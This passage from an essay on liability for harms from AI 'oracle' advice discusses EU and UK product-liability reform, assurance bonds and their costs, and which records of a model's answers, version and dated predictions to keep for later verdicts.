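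The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want to revive it, while the centre-right thinks the EU already has enough rules. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Law Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

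### Assurance bonds

A right to compensation is worth little if the company that owes it has gone bankrupt by the time the harm appears. The economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a remedy in 1990, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*. Before starting a risky project, a company would deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage it might do. The deposit would earn interest, and the company would get some or all of it back as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than feared. If damage did happen, the money would pay for repairs and possibly compensation.

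A bond would make the company selling the oracle's drug pay for some of the uncertainty about it. The company would also have a reason to investigate side effects, because good evidence would bring its money back sooner. Under ordinary liability rules, a company may prefer not to investigate them.

*Limits to environmental bonds* (1993), by Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy, raises several objections. Many companies can't afford to lock up so much money, which would favour large ones. Whoever holds the bond may be tempted to find a reason to keep it. Similar bonds work best where the parties can agree in advance on what could go wrong and what it would cost, as with a mining company that has to fill in its pit. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a side effect that biologists don't yet know about.

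A longer wait makes the bond more costly. Suppose a company could earn 10 per cent a year on its money and the bond earns 4 per cent. Locking up $1 billion for ten years would cost the company about $430 million in today's money, even if it got everything back. Over sixty years the cost would be about $965 million, almost as much as a $1 billion tax. The bond would also lose most of its effect on the company's behaviour, because the refund would be worth only about $35 million today.

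It would help if the regulator returned the drug company's bond in stages, such as half after ten years without trouble and the rest after twenty-five. The company would still have to give up the money before anyone could rule out the slowest side effects. An insurer could also guarantee the sum for a yearly fee, so that smaller companies wouldn't have to raise it all at once, but the insurer would need to stay in business for as long as the risk lasted.

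### What to record

A late verdict is useful only if people can still tell which answer it is about, so they have to write the details down when they start using the answer:

- **The question.** They should keep the exact wording and any files they gave the oracle. "Which molecule slows the disease?" and "Which molecule slows the disease in people over seventy?" can have different right answers.
- **The answer.** This includes the oracle's stated probability and its reasons. If it gave the drug a 60 per cent chance, one failure says little about its calibration.
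- **The model version.** A product name is not enough, because developers change models without changing the name. The record should also show the settings and whether the model could search the web.
- **The predicted results, with dates.** An entry might read "blood marker up by 10 units within a year, and a fifth fewer heart attacks by year ten". Without a date, someone can always claim that it is too early to judge.
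- **Where people applied the answer.** For a drug this means patients and batches, and for a material it means buildings. Engineers often had no such record for aerated concrete.

Someone other than the developer should hold a dated copy, so that nobody can improve the predictions afterwards.

The new EU rules give companies some reason to keep such records. Courts will presume that a product is defective if its manufacturer fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, and the preamble extends this presumption to products that lack legally required logging. Germany's law goes further and lets courts order third parties, including software providers, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman. An oracle's developer might therefore have to produce its records in a case against a drug company.

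A drug company may need to keep its records for at least 25 years, because that is the deadline for claims over slow injuries. Records for the building material must last sixty years, by which time the developer, the builder and the software that opens the files may all be gone. A printed copy kept with the building's papers might be the most likely to last.
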